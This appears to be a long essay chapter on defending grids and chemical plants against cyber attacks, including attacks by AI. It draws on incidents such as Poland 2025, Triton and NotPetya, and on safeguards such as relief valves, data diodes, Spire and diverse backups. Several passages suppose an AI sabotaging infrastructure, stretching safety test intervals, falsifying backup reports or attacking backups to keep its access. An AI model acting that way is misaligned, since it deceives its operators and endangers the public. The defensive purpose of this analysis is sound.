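On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large heat and power plant. CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, says in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that all the attacks were purely destructive.

Each farm connects to the grid through a substation that usually has no staff. The attackers wrecked the controllers that carry readings and commands between the substation and the local grid company. The grid companies could no longer control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating.

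The farms could keep running without the remote link, but this doesn't show that their generators were well protected. CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk, though losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. In two cases the attackers also shut down protection relays, as others had tried to do near Kyiv in 2016.

Many of the farms had divided their networks with software settings. The attackers had administrator rights on the firewalls that enforced the division, so they could have removed it even if they hadn't found an account with access to everything. They also changed passwords and network addresses on other equipment to slow repairs.

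A second report, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026), describes an attack on a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The attackers reached the plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with remote equipment. The network was separate from the internet, but its settings let any device on it contact any other, including one at the heat plant.

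As a precaution, the grid company required its messages to reach the wind farm's controller over a simple serial link, which is harder to use to get into other systems, and the farm complied. But nobody had set a rule for the port used to administer the farm's mobile router, and that port was connected to the network the attackers had already entered.

At the heat plant, the attackers stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. They were active from about 5:30 until 10:10 in the morning. Operators began recovering at about 7:30, while the attackers were still active, by resetting the controllers and reloading backups of their programs. Customers did not lose heat or power. The successful recovery is encouraging, but the published timeline doesn't show the attackers trying to undo the repairs.

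The reset also erased the controllers' logs, which made the investigation harder. Staff at first blamed contractors doing maintenance, as staff at Maroochy had blamed installation errors. CERT Polska now advises companies that can't check the security of a private mobile network to trust it no more than the internet.

The attacks provide little evidence about AI. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of the file-wiping program used against the manufacturer. That part was apparently meant to save time, but it ran more slowly than overwriting whole files would have.

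### One-way data links

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other, so no software can send a signal back. A plant can use one to send readings to its head office without giving anyone there a way to send commands.

Many programs wait for the receiver to confirm each message, and a diode blocks the confirmation. ASD's ACSC warns that a badly deployed diode can disrupt operations in this way. Extra software can imitate the missing replies, but those imitations don't show that the data arrived.

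A diode that points outward also keeps sending information to anyone who has broken into the head office. An AI there could watch how operators respond to a failure, then use what it learns to direct an attack by another route, such as hijacked appliances. Operators may therefore want to cut even a one-way link in an emergency. A diode that points inward, for example to deliver weather forecasts, offers much less protection because it can also deliver false data or malware.

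Neither a data diode nor separate hardware stops people from carrying malware into a plant. If a supplier's engineer connects the same laptop to 50 plants a year, an adversary that infects the laptop could reach all 50 within a year without crossing any of their network boundaries.

Even when separation fails to keep malware out, it can remove much of an AI's speed advantage. The adversary would get only one visit at a time from the engineer's laptop, and would learn the result only if the laptop carried it back out. If the model in Booz Allen's mock factory had depended on such a laptop, its second attempt to change the displays might have come a year after the first.

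### Triton, 2017

Many chemical plants have a safety instrumented system, which stops the process when conditions become dangerous and runs on separate computers from those that normally control the process. In 2017, malware known as Triton reached such a system at a petrochemical plant, which *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) places in Saudi Arabia.

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the Triton attack to a Russian government research institute. The safety system had its own hardware, but the attackers still reached it from the office network through the operational technology (OT) network. Triton could have stopped the safety controllers from shutting the plant down in an emergency, or made them behave dangerously.

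Bugs in the Triton malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected. The plant automatically went into a safe state, and the investigation that followed found the malware. The controllers' design deserves some credit, because they responded to an unexpected fault by stopping the process. But a more careful attacker might not have caused the fault. The attackers later broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded, as an adaptive adversary would before trying again.

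The controllers also had physical key switches, which engineers were supposed to turn to a programming position only to change the software. According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, someone had left the switches on six controllers in that position out of laziness, because the walk from the control room took ten minutes.

CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) reports that the malware checked the key's position before installing itself, so the correct position would probably have stopped this version. But once the malware was installed, the controller carried out the attackers' commands whatever the key's position, and turning the key back would not have removed them. A full reset would have removed the malware, because it existed only in the controller's working memory.

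Even careful use of the key leaves the controller exposed to an attacker who can wait. Suppose engineers change the software 20 times a year, at even intervals, and turn the key for an hour each time. The controller is then open to changes only 0.2% of the time, so an attack at a random moment would almost always fail. But an attacker already on the engineers' computer could wait for the next change, on average about nine days.

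The engineers' computer therefore needs protection too. The FBI recommends never connecting it to any network except the safety network, and scanning memory sticks and discs before use. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises cleaning any laptop that has been on another network before connecting it to the safety network, and removing the key from the switch. Both also recommend an alarm that tells operators when the key is in the programming position. An attacker who controls the displays could hide that alarm, so someone should also regularly check the keys in person.

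CISA points out that an attacker who damaged the process controls and the safety system together could harm people, unless the plant had other safety mechanisms. Mechanical devices can provide this protection.

### Relief valves, fuses and overspeed trips

In a simple relief valve, a spring holds a plug over an opening in a pressure vessel. When the pressure gets too high, it pushes the plug up and some of the contents escape to a safe place. The pressure itself operates the valve, so a false reading on a screen doesn't affect it.

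Other devices work in a similar way:

- A fuse contains a piece of metal that melts when the current is too high.
- A mechanical overspeed trip has a weight on a turbine's shaft. If the shaft spins too fast, the weight moves outward against a spring and releases a latch that cuts off the steam.
- A Buchholz relay, fitted to many large oil-filled transformers, has floats that move when a fault produces gas or a surge of oil. They close an electrical contact that can trip a circuit breaker directly.

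In *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (2019), Marszal and McGlone argue that safeguards like these explain why cyber attacks had caused so little physical damage to industrial plants. The safeguards are probably part of the reason, but many attackers may also not have been trying to destroy anything.

An adversary can exploit a safety device even when it works as designed. Some plants use a rupture disc, a thin piece of metal that tears at a set pressure, instead of a relief valve. A relief valve can close again by itself, but staff have to replace a torn disc before they restart. An attacker who burst dozens of discs might keep the plant closed until enough spares arrived, even without damaging anything else.

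Repeated attacks can also do harm that a single accident would not. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives the example of a vessel reaching 1.3 times its maximum working pressure. One such event probably won't cause a serious failure, but repetition could weaken the metal until the vessel leaks. AIChE also advises engineers to check where a relief device discharges, because the released material can create a new hazard.

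Mechanical devices need regular testing because a stuck valve looks much like a working one. If a valve develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per year and staff test it every T years, the average probability that it is stuck is roughly λT/2. With λ at 0.01 and a test every two years, the probability is 1%. A trusted AI that plans maintenance could raise this to about 5% by stretching the interval to ten years, without touching the valve. A tag on the valve with the date of its last test would let staff notice the delay without relying on the AI's records.

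### Finding hazards that lack a physical safeguard

Marszal and McGlone's book sets out a method for finding where a plant needs such devices. It starts from a process hazard analysis, a list of possible accidents with their causes, consequences and safeguards. American law requires hazardous plants to prepare one and revalidate it every five years. An analyst then goes through the list as follows:

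1. Take the next hazard and ask whether a digital command could cause it. If not, move on.
2. Mark every safeguard that an attacker could defeat digitally. If at least one remains unmarked, move on.
3. If the attacker could defeat all of them, look at the consequences. Leave minor ones to ordinary cyber security.
4. If the consequences are serious, add a safeguard that no digital command can defeat, or set a higher standard of cyber security for the control system.
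5. Repeat until the list is finished.

In the book's terms, a hazard is "hackable" only if its cause and all its safeguards are hackable, so a single safeguard that cannot be reached digitally makes the hazard not hackable.

One of the book's examples is a vessel that separates liquid from high-pressure fuel gas. If the valve on the gas outlet closes, pressure builds and the vessel could burst, causing a fire or explosion. The vessel has an alarm and a relief valve. Suppose it also has a digital trip, a computer that automatically shuts off the incoming gas.

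| Cause or safeguard | Can an attacker reach it digitally? |
|---|---|
| Cause: the outlet valve closes | Yes, through the control system |
| Alarm that tells an operator to act | Yes, by hiding the alarm and freezing the display |
| Digital trip | Yes, as Triton showed |
| Relief valve | No |

The vessel passes the review only because it has the relief valve. Without it, the answer to every review question would be yes, and the plant would have to add a safeguard or improve its cyber security.

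An ordinary accident analysis might not show how important the relief valve is. Suppose the alarm fails to prevent the accident 10% of the time, the trip and the relief valve each fail 1% of the time, and these failures are independent. The table gives the chance that the vessel exceeds its safe pressure after the outlet valve closes.

| | Accidental closure | Attacker who controls all the computers |
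|---|---|---|
| With the relief valve | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Without the relief valve | 1 in 1,000 | Certain |

One in 1,000 might be acceptable if the outlet valve rarely fails, so a plant could reasonably have decided it didn't need the relief valve. That decision would leave it with no protection against an attacker.

The table also shows that Marszal and McGlone slightly overstate when they write that a cyber attack cannot cause a hazard that has an unhackable safeguard. The attacker can't make the relief valve fail, but the valve might fail by chance. If an attacker closed the outlets of 50 similar vessels, there would be a 39% chance that at least one relief valve failed.

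### When a relief valve cannot help

Some hazards have no simple mechanical safeguard. Marszal's *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants* describes a reactor that stays cool only while hydrogen flows into it. If the flow stops, the reaction heats itself faster and faster until the vessel and pipes melt. Neither a relief valve nor a stronger vessel can prevent this, because there is no limit to the temperature.

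His solution is an analog copy of the digital trip. A separate temperature sensor sends a current that varies with temperature, and a simple relay cuts the power to a shut-off valve when the current passes a set level. The valve then closes without any instruction from a computer. However, the digital trip uses the same valve, so neither trip will work if the valve sticks.

Engineers also have to check that an analog copy contains no software. Marszal and McGlone suggest that some copies could share the existing temperature transmitter. This is safe by their own rule only if an attacker can't reach the transmitter digitally, but many modern transmitters contain small computers.

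The alternative is to set a security level, a standard for how well the control system must resist attack. Marszal assigns level 2 if the reactor fire could kill one person, and level 4 if a toxic cloud could kill several people outside the plant. Level 2 is meant to protect against attackers with general skills and few resources, and level 4 against attackers with specialist skills and extensive resources. Most plants would need difficult and expensive changes to reach level 4.

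AI makes these levels harder to rely on, because a plant that prepared for an unskilled attacker might face one who, like the Monterrey attacker, gets the missing knowledge from an AI. An analog trip, by contrast, works the same way regardless of the attacker's skill.

### Accidents that happen together

The review can check only the hazards on its list. *Cybersecurity Consideration in Process Hazard Analysis* (Cormier and Ng, 2018) notes that traditional analyses are generally based on unintentional causes, such as human error or failed equipment. An analyst might therefore leave out combinations of failures that only an attacker is likely to cause.

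Relief valves often send gas through shared pipes to a flare, which burns it. Suppose the flare can handle gas from only three vessels at once, because no likely accident involves more. An attacker who closed the outlets of ten vessels could overload it. A review that checks each vessel separately would pass all ten, since each has its own relief valve. An analyst should therefore also consider groups of hazards that one attacker could trigger together.

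Similar reviews are becoming part of normal safety work. According to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, the international standard for safety instrumented systems now requires a security risk assessment. A procedure published by ISA, an automation engineers' society, includes the same search for hazards whose cause and safeguards can all be hacked.

The review also fits within Cyber-Informed Engineering, a broader approach developed at Idaho National Laboratory. Engineers using this approach think about cyber attacks from the start of a design. They begin with the consequences they can't accept, and prevent or limit them by physical means where they can. The US Department of Energy published a national strategy for the approach in 2022. Besides looking for missing safeguards, engineers consider whether a function needs digital control, what other systems it depends on, and how it could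 keep running during an attack.

Physical design can sometimes remove a hazard completely. Marszal, in *Security PHA Review*, suggests building an oil pipeline from pipes that can withstand more pressure than its pump can produce. The pump then can't burst the pipes, even if an attacker controls it.

### Cost, visibility and updates

Physical safeguards cost money, especially if a plant has to stop production to install them. Marszal and McGlone call the common ones inexpensive, but they work for a consultancy that advises on industrial safety. A device that costs $200,000 over a 20-year life would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a $100 million accident during that time by at least 0.2 percentage points. A relief valve also protects against ordinary accidents, and that protection alone may justify its cost. Separate networks are harder to justify this way because most of their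 benefit comes from stopping attacks.

Separation also makes it harder for engineers to see and fix problems remotely. A data diode that only sends data outward still lets them see the readings, but someone has to travel to the site to change a setting. Like manual switching, this can lengthen ordinary outages.

Physically separated systems take longer to update, since somebody may have to carry each update in. But connected equipment doesn't always get updates quickly either. In June 2018, the manufacturer of the safety controllers that Triton attacked fixed the flaw it had used, but almost four years later the FBI warned that vulnerable versions were still in use. Each update also gives malware a chance to get into a separated system, and a plant that updates every month opens the system 12 times a year, compared with four times if it updates every three months. The better schedule depends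 on whether unrepaired flaws or infected updates are the greater danger, a choice that doesn't arise for devices without software, such as relief valves.

### Work that needs a computer

No passive device can balance a grid, because balancing requires forecasting demand, choosing which power stations run, and adjusting them as conditions change. A mechanical governor, which senses a turbine's speed with spinning weights, can open the steam valve when the frequency falls, but it can't detect that a line hundreds of kilometres away is about to overload.

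Shutting down is a much better response for a chemical plant than for a grid. The plant attacked with Triton became safe when it stopped, but stopping a grid cuts off its customers' power. Relays spread the 2025 blackout in Spain by disconnecting power stations, and mechanical relays could have done the same. An adversary that only wanted an outage might try to set off such relays.

Devices without software are therefore most useful for protecting equipment that would take years to replace. A fuse or a Buchholz relay may not prevent a blackout, but it can save a transformer that operators need to restart the grid. Computers can still balance supply and demand, as long as physical limits stop them from destroying the equipment they control.

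### Robots that can turn a valve

A hand-operated valve is out of a computer's reach only if the computer cannot get a person or a robot to turn it. In his slides, Marszal describes a person manually opening a valve as "not hackable yet". An adversary might already be able to persuade a worker to do it, and one that controlled a networked robot able to turn valves would not need to persuade anyone.

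A plant that buys such a robot should repeat the hazard review and mark every manual control the robot can reach. Even relief valves may need checking again. Many have a hand-operated valve beneath them, which staff close to remove the relief valve for testing, and closing it disables the protection. Padlocking the lower valve open and keeping the key where the robot can't go would prevent this.

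No known attack on infrastructure seems to have used a robot in this way. But plants often keep their pressure vessels for decades, so a safeguard that relies on the absence of robots may stop working while the vessel is still in use.

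## Diversity, redundancy and backup copies

The usual protection against a computer failing is a spare computer. Spares work well against wear, because two identical machines rarely break in the same hour. They work less well against software flaws. If a message crashes one controller, an identical spare that takes over and receives the same message will crash too. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991) points out that redundant hardware benefits because failures from physical wear are independent, and that this reasoning doesn't carry over directly to software.

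An adversary who finds such a message can send it whenever it likes. As the earlier example of three backups showed, a fourth identical backup then adds almost no protection. The alternative is to use diverse backups, which differ in design, supplier or physical principle so that they don't share the flaw.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

One way to get diversity is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same job and the system runs them all and accepts the majority's answer. This assumes that programs written independently also fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

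Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran each program on a million more tests.

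Six of the programs never failed, and all the others were right more than 99% of the time. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the million tests. The published statistics imply that this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Programs from the two universities also failed together. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

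About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and they were mostly subtle. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles would give the same result as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They cautioned that the result came from one small problem and did not show that N-version programming never works.

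Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. A repeat of the experiment with AI coding systems supports the original result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to systems built on 23 different models, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. More than one program failed on 429 of a million further tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

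Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three deciding by majority. About 68% of the possible groups never failed, but the rest averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, probably because two of their members usually shared the same mistake. Voting removed most of the mistakes that only one program made and left the shared ones. This works well against random inputs, but an adversary would look for an input on which the majority is wrong.

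A utility can't rule out such inputs by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need. To observe one failure in a system that fails once in a billion hours, testers would have to run it for about 114,000 years on average, or run many copies at once.

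### Spire, a control system that expects intruders

Grid operators usually control substations through a central server, which collects readings and sends commands. A second server often stands by in case the main one fails. The second server protects against a crash but not against an intruder who takes over the main server and sends false commands from it.

*Deploying Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid* (Babay, Schultz and colleagues, 2019) describes Spire, a control system that keeps working while an attacker controls some of its servers. The servers agree on every command by voting, using a type of protocol designed to work even when some computers send false messages. Spire also regularly takes each server down and restores it to a known clean state, so an intruder can't keep control of one indefinitely.

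Spire needs 3f + 2k + 1 servers to tolerate an attacker who controls f of them while k others are down for refreshing. With n servers, Spire can't wait for more than n − f − k replies, because the remaining servers may never respond. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f − 2k servers. This overlap must be larger than f so that it always includes an honest server, which will not support two conflicting decisions, so n must be at least 3f + 2k + 1. Handling one intrusion and one refresh at a time therefore takes six servers, four of which must agree. Any two groups of four share at least two servers, and the attacker controls at most one of those.

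Six identical servers would all be vulnerable to the same attack, so each Spire server runs a different build of the program, which behaves the same way but has a different internal layout. Each refresh installs a new build. An attack that depends on the layout is therefore very unlikely to work on two servers. Every build would still contain any mistake in the program's logic, though, and the builds don't vary the operating system. Babay and colleagues dealt with the operating system by using a recent, stripped-down version with few entry points for an attacker.

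In April 2017, attackers from Sandia National Laboratories tested Spire and a commercial control system at another government laboratory. The commercial system followed officially recommended practice, but the attackers took control of one of its industrial controllers within a few hours, starting from the office network. They made no progress against Spire from the office network, and two days of attacks from inside the control network also failed. On the third day, the organisers gave them increasing control of one Spire server, and eventually full control of it, along with Spire's source code, but they still couldn't disrupt the system.

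The comparison is weaker evidence about diversity than it seems. Babay and colleagues attribute most of the success of the first two days to how they had set up the network and encrypted its traffic. Spire also ran on only four servers and didn't refresh them automatically. It did keep working with an intruder in one server, but the attackers had little time, and Babay and colleagues accept that the attackers might have succeeded with more.

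In early 2018 Spire ran with all six servers for six days at a Hawaiian power plant that was connected to the grid but no longer generating. It controlled three real circuit breakers and updated its displays faster than the plant's commercial system did. Nobody attacked it there, so the trial shows that the full design can work in a power plant but not how well it resists intruders.

### A second AI as a backup

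A utility that uses AI to schedule its generators might want another AI to check the schedule or take over the scheduling. A copy of the same model is a poor choice, because it would share any flaw from training that made the original fail or turn against its operators. A model from another company seems safer.

The evidence suggests that using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies, which are the ones a utility would presumably choose.

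Some of that agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in a study of 38 models and still found that most pairs agreed on errors more than chance would explain. To see whether they could predict which pairs would fail differently, they used a compression program to measure how similar the models' writing was. The least similar pairs still had about half as much excess agreement as the most similar ones.

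*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that coming from different companies is only weak evidence that models are independent, because companies train on overlapping public data, build on common base models and use the same tests. In a small experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using a checker from another model family did not reduce shared errors. Shared errors depended instead on how differently the two particular models behaved.

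Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In forecasting, which matters more to a grid, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different models. The average of k equally good forecasters whose errors have a correlation of r is about as good as the average of k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

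Programming is a partial exception. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models and found that the stronger ones failed in more distinctive ways, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found for multiple-choice questions. Even so, a vote among five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and 24% when all five programs came from the same model.

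All of these studies measured honest mistakes, whereas an adversary would be trying to cause mistakes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found that attacks that worked on one well-defended model often also worked on other companies' models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer distinct attacks are enough to defeat a group of models that learned from the same larger model.

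A second AI is still worth having if it is cheap, but a utility shouldn't count it as an independent backup without measuring how often the two AIs fail together. A more independent check on a generator schedule would be a short, ordinary program that adds up the planned output, compares it with demand on similar days and rejects any schedule that leaves too little in reserve. It would miss subtle problems that an AI might catch, but it can't make a language model's mistakes or be swayed by arguments.

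### Maersk and the server in Ghana

Backup copies of data are also a form of redundancy, and an attacker who wants to prevent a recovery will look for them. In June 2017 the destructive malware NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping company Maersk. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that control who may use which computers. They constantly copied their data to each other so that any one could replace any other, but nobody had planned for losing them all at once.

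The malware wiped all of Maersk's domain controllers except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. The Ghana office's internet connection was too slow to send the data to the recovery team in England, so staff carried it there by plane. Maersk's chairman later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.

Maersk had plenty of copies, but they all ran the same software and all but one were connected to the network. The exception, a server in Ghana, survived only because it was offline.

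CISA's ransomware guidance advises organisations to keep backups offline because attackers commonly try to delete or encrypt any they can reach. Victims without backups are more likely to pay the ransom. An AI protecting its own access would also have reason to attack these backups.

An offline copy can still be useless if it was made after the attackers broke in. The attackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 had been in the power companies' networks for more than six months. A company that kept only 90 days of backups would have had no copy from before the break-in. Keeping copies of different ages helps, though the older ones will lack recent changes to the grid.

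Restoring 20 terabytes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes more than 18 days, so a utility may need a full copy at each important site. It should practise restoring from these copies on equipment that its everyday systems don't control. If a trusted AI manages the backups, its reports are not good evidence that the backups are complete.

### The cost of uniformity

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost systems they relied on, although nobody had attacked them. A spare computer was no help if it ran Windows and had received the same update, but Apple and Linux computers kept working.

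CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed couldn't stay on long enough to receive a correction. Staff had to repair a large number by hand. If a company had 10,000 such computers and each repair took 15 minutes, the work would take 2,500 hours, or just over two days with 50 technicians on duty around the clock.

Uniformity does have advantages. One team can learn one system thoroughly, keep one set of spare parts and fix a flaw everywhere at once. A utility with three kinds of controller needs people who understand all three, and small utilities may not be able to afford them.

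Staggering updates is cheaper. If a utility had updated its backup control room a week after its main one, the CrowdStrike fault would have affected only the main room. Staggering works much less well against an adversary who has tampered with an update, because malware can lie dormant until every computer has it. The delay also leaves the backup room exposed to known flaws for another week.

### When the attacker's labour is cheap

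Much of the case for diversity is that it makes an attacker work harder. If six controllers have different designs, the attacker needs six ways in instead of one, which might once have taken scarce specialists months to find. AI weakens this argument. In AISI's hardest test, a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, and at that price six attacks would cost about $1,000. Real controllers may be far harder to break into than the simulated office network in that test, but labour costs alone no longer seem likely to stop a serious attacker.

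AI gives defenders cheap labour too. Ron and colleagues got 48 working programs out of 69 attempts, which would have been very expensive with human teams. A system like Spire can also produce new builds automatically, so the attacker has to start again after each refresh. Suppose six servers take turns to refresh, each once every 24 hours, and an attacker needs 15 hours to break into a new build. If it works on all six at once, it will control each server for the last nine hours of each cycle. It will usually control two or three at the same time, which is more than Spire can tolerate. If each server refreshes every 12 hours instead, the attacker never finishes. But a faster AI would force the defenders to refresh more often, and a flaw in the program's logic would let it into every new build immediately.

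Diversity also increases an attacker's risk of exposure, even when labour is cheap. If each break-in has an independent 20% chance of alerting the operators, six break-ins have a 74% chance of alerting them at least once. AI models so far seem to have improved less at hiding than at breaking in. An attacker can lower the risk by practising on its own copy of the target system, which is easy to get if the target is software that anyone can download and harder if it is a specialised relay.

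The table compares kinds of diversity by the work they create for the attacker.

| What differs between the backups | What they may still share | Extra work for the attacker | Can an AI do it remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The build of one program | Logic mistakes, operating system | A new way in for each build | Yes |
| The program itself | The specification, common mistakes | A flaw to find in each program | Mostly |
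| The supplier | Chips, software libraries, communication standards | Each product to study, or each supplier to break into | Partly, if it can get the products |
| The location | Remote control from one place | None for a remote attack, a visit to each site for a physical one | Not the visits |
| The physical principle | A valve, a power supply, the building | A person at the device | No |

AI therefore weakens diversity between programs more than any other kind. Such diversity is still useful against accidents and less capable attackers. Using different suppliers should hold up somewhat better, if their products really are different inside. Pairing a digital trip with a relief valve adds the most protection, because an attacker can't defeat the valve by working harder on the software.

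Diversity can also make a partial failure more likely. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking each design. If all of a utility's substations use one design, there is a 10% chance of losing them all. If they are evenly divided among six designs, there is a 47% chance of losing at least a sixth of them, but only a one in a million chance of losing everything. The average loss is the same. Using six designs is much better for a restart, because operators need some working substations to rebuild from. But diversity would be worse for secrecy if six systems of different designs all held the same secret restoration plan, since the attacker would need to break into only one to get it.

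### Many generators, few controllers

Replacing a few large power stations with many small generators looks like an extreme form of diversity by location. Stockton (2025), in *Surfing the Wave*, counts more than five million solar installations in the United States. He argues that such a grid would complicate an enemy's plans, because the enemy would have to disrupt far more targets to cause a blackout.

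The advantage depends on how those installations are controlled. An attacker who wanted to remove 3,000 MW of generation could disable three large power stations or 600,000 rooftop solar systems producing 5 kilowatts each. Visiting 600,000 roofs would be impractical, but if one company controls all of those systems through the same software, the attacker has only one target, and it may be less well protected than a power station.

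Stockton sees the same danger in energy aggregators, which combine the output of many small generators. Their weak security is also a problem for islanding. Generators can also fail together without a common controller. In Spain in 2025, high voltage disconnected dozens of plants with different owners within seconds.

Grid companies could limit the damage by treating everything that one command or one flaw can switch off as a single large power station. The 2,700 MW reserve in Texas would cover the loss of about 540,000 rooftop systems of 5 kilowatts, so under that rule no aggregator there should control more than that number, and no single make of inverter should be used in more. The limit on inverters would be harder to enforce, because homeowners choose their own equipment and two brands may contain the same software.
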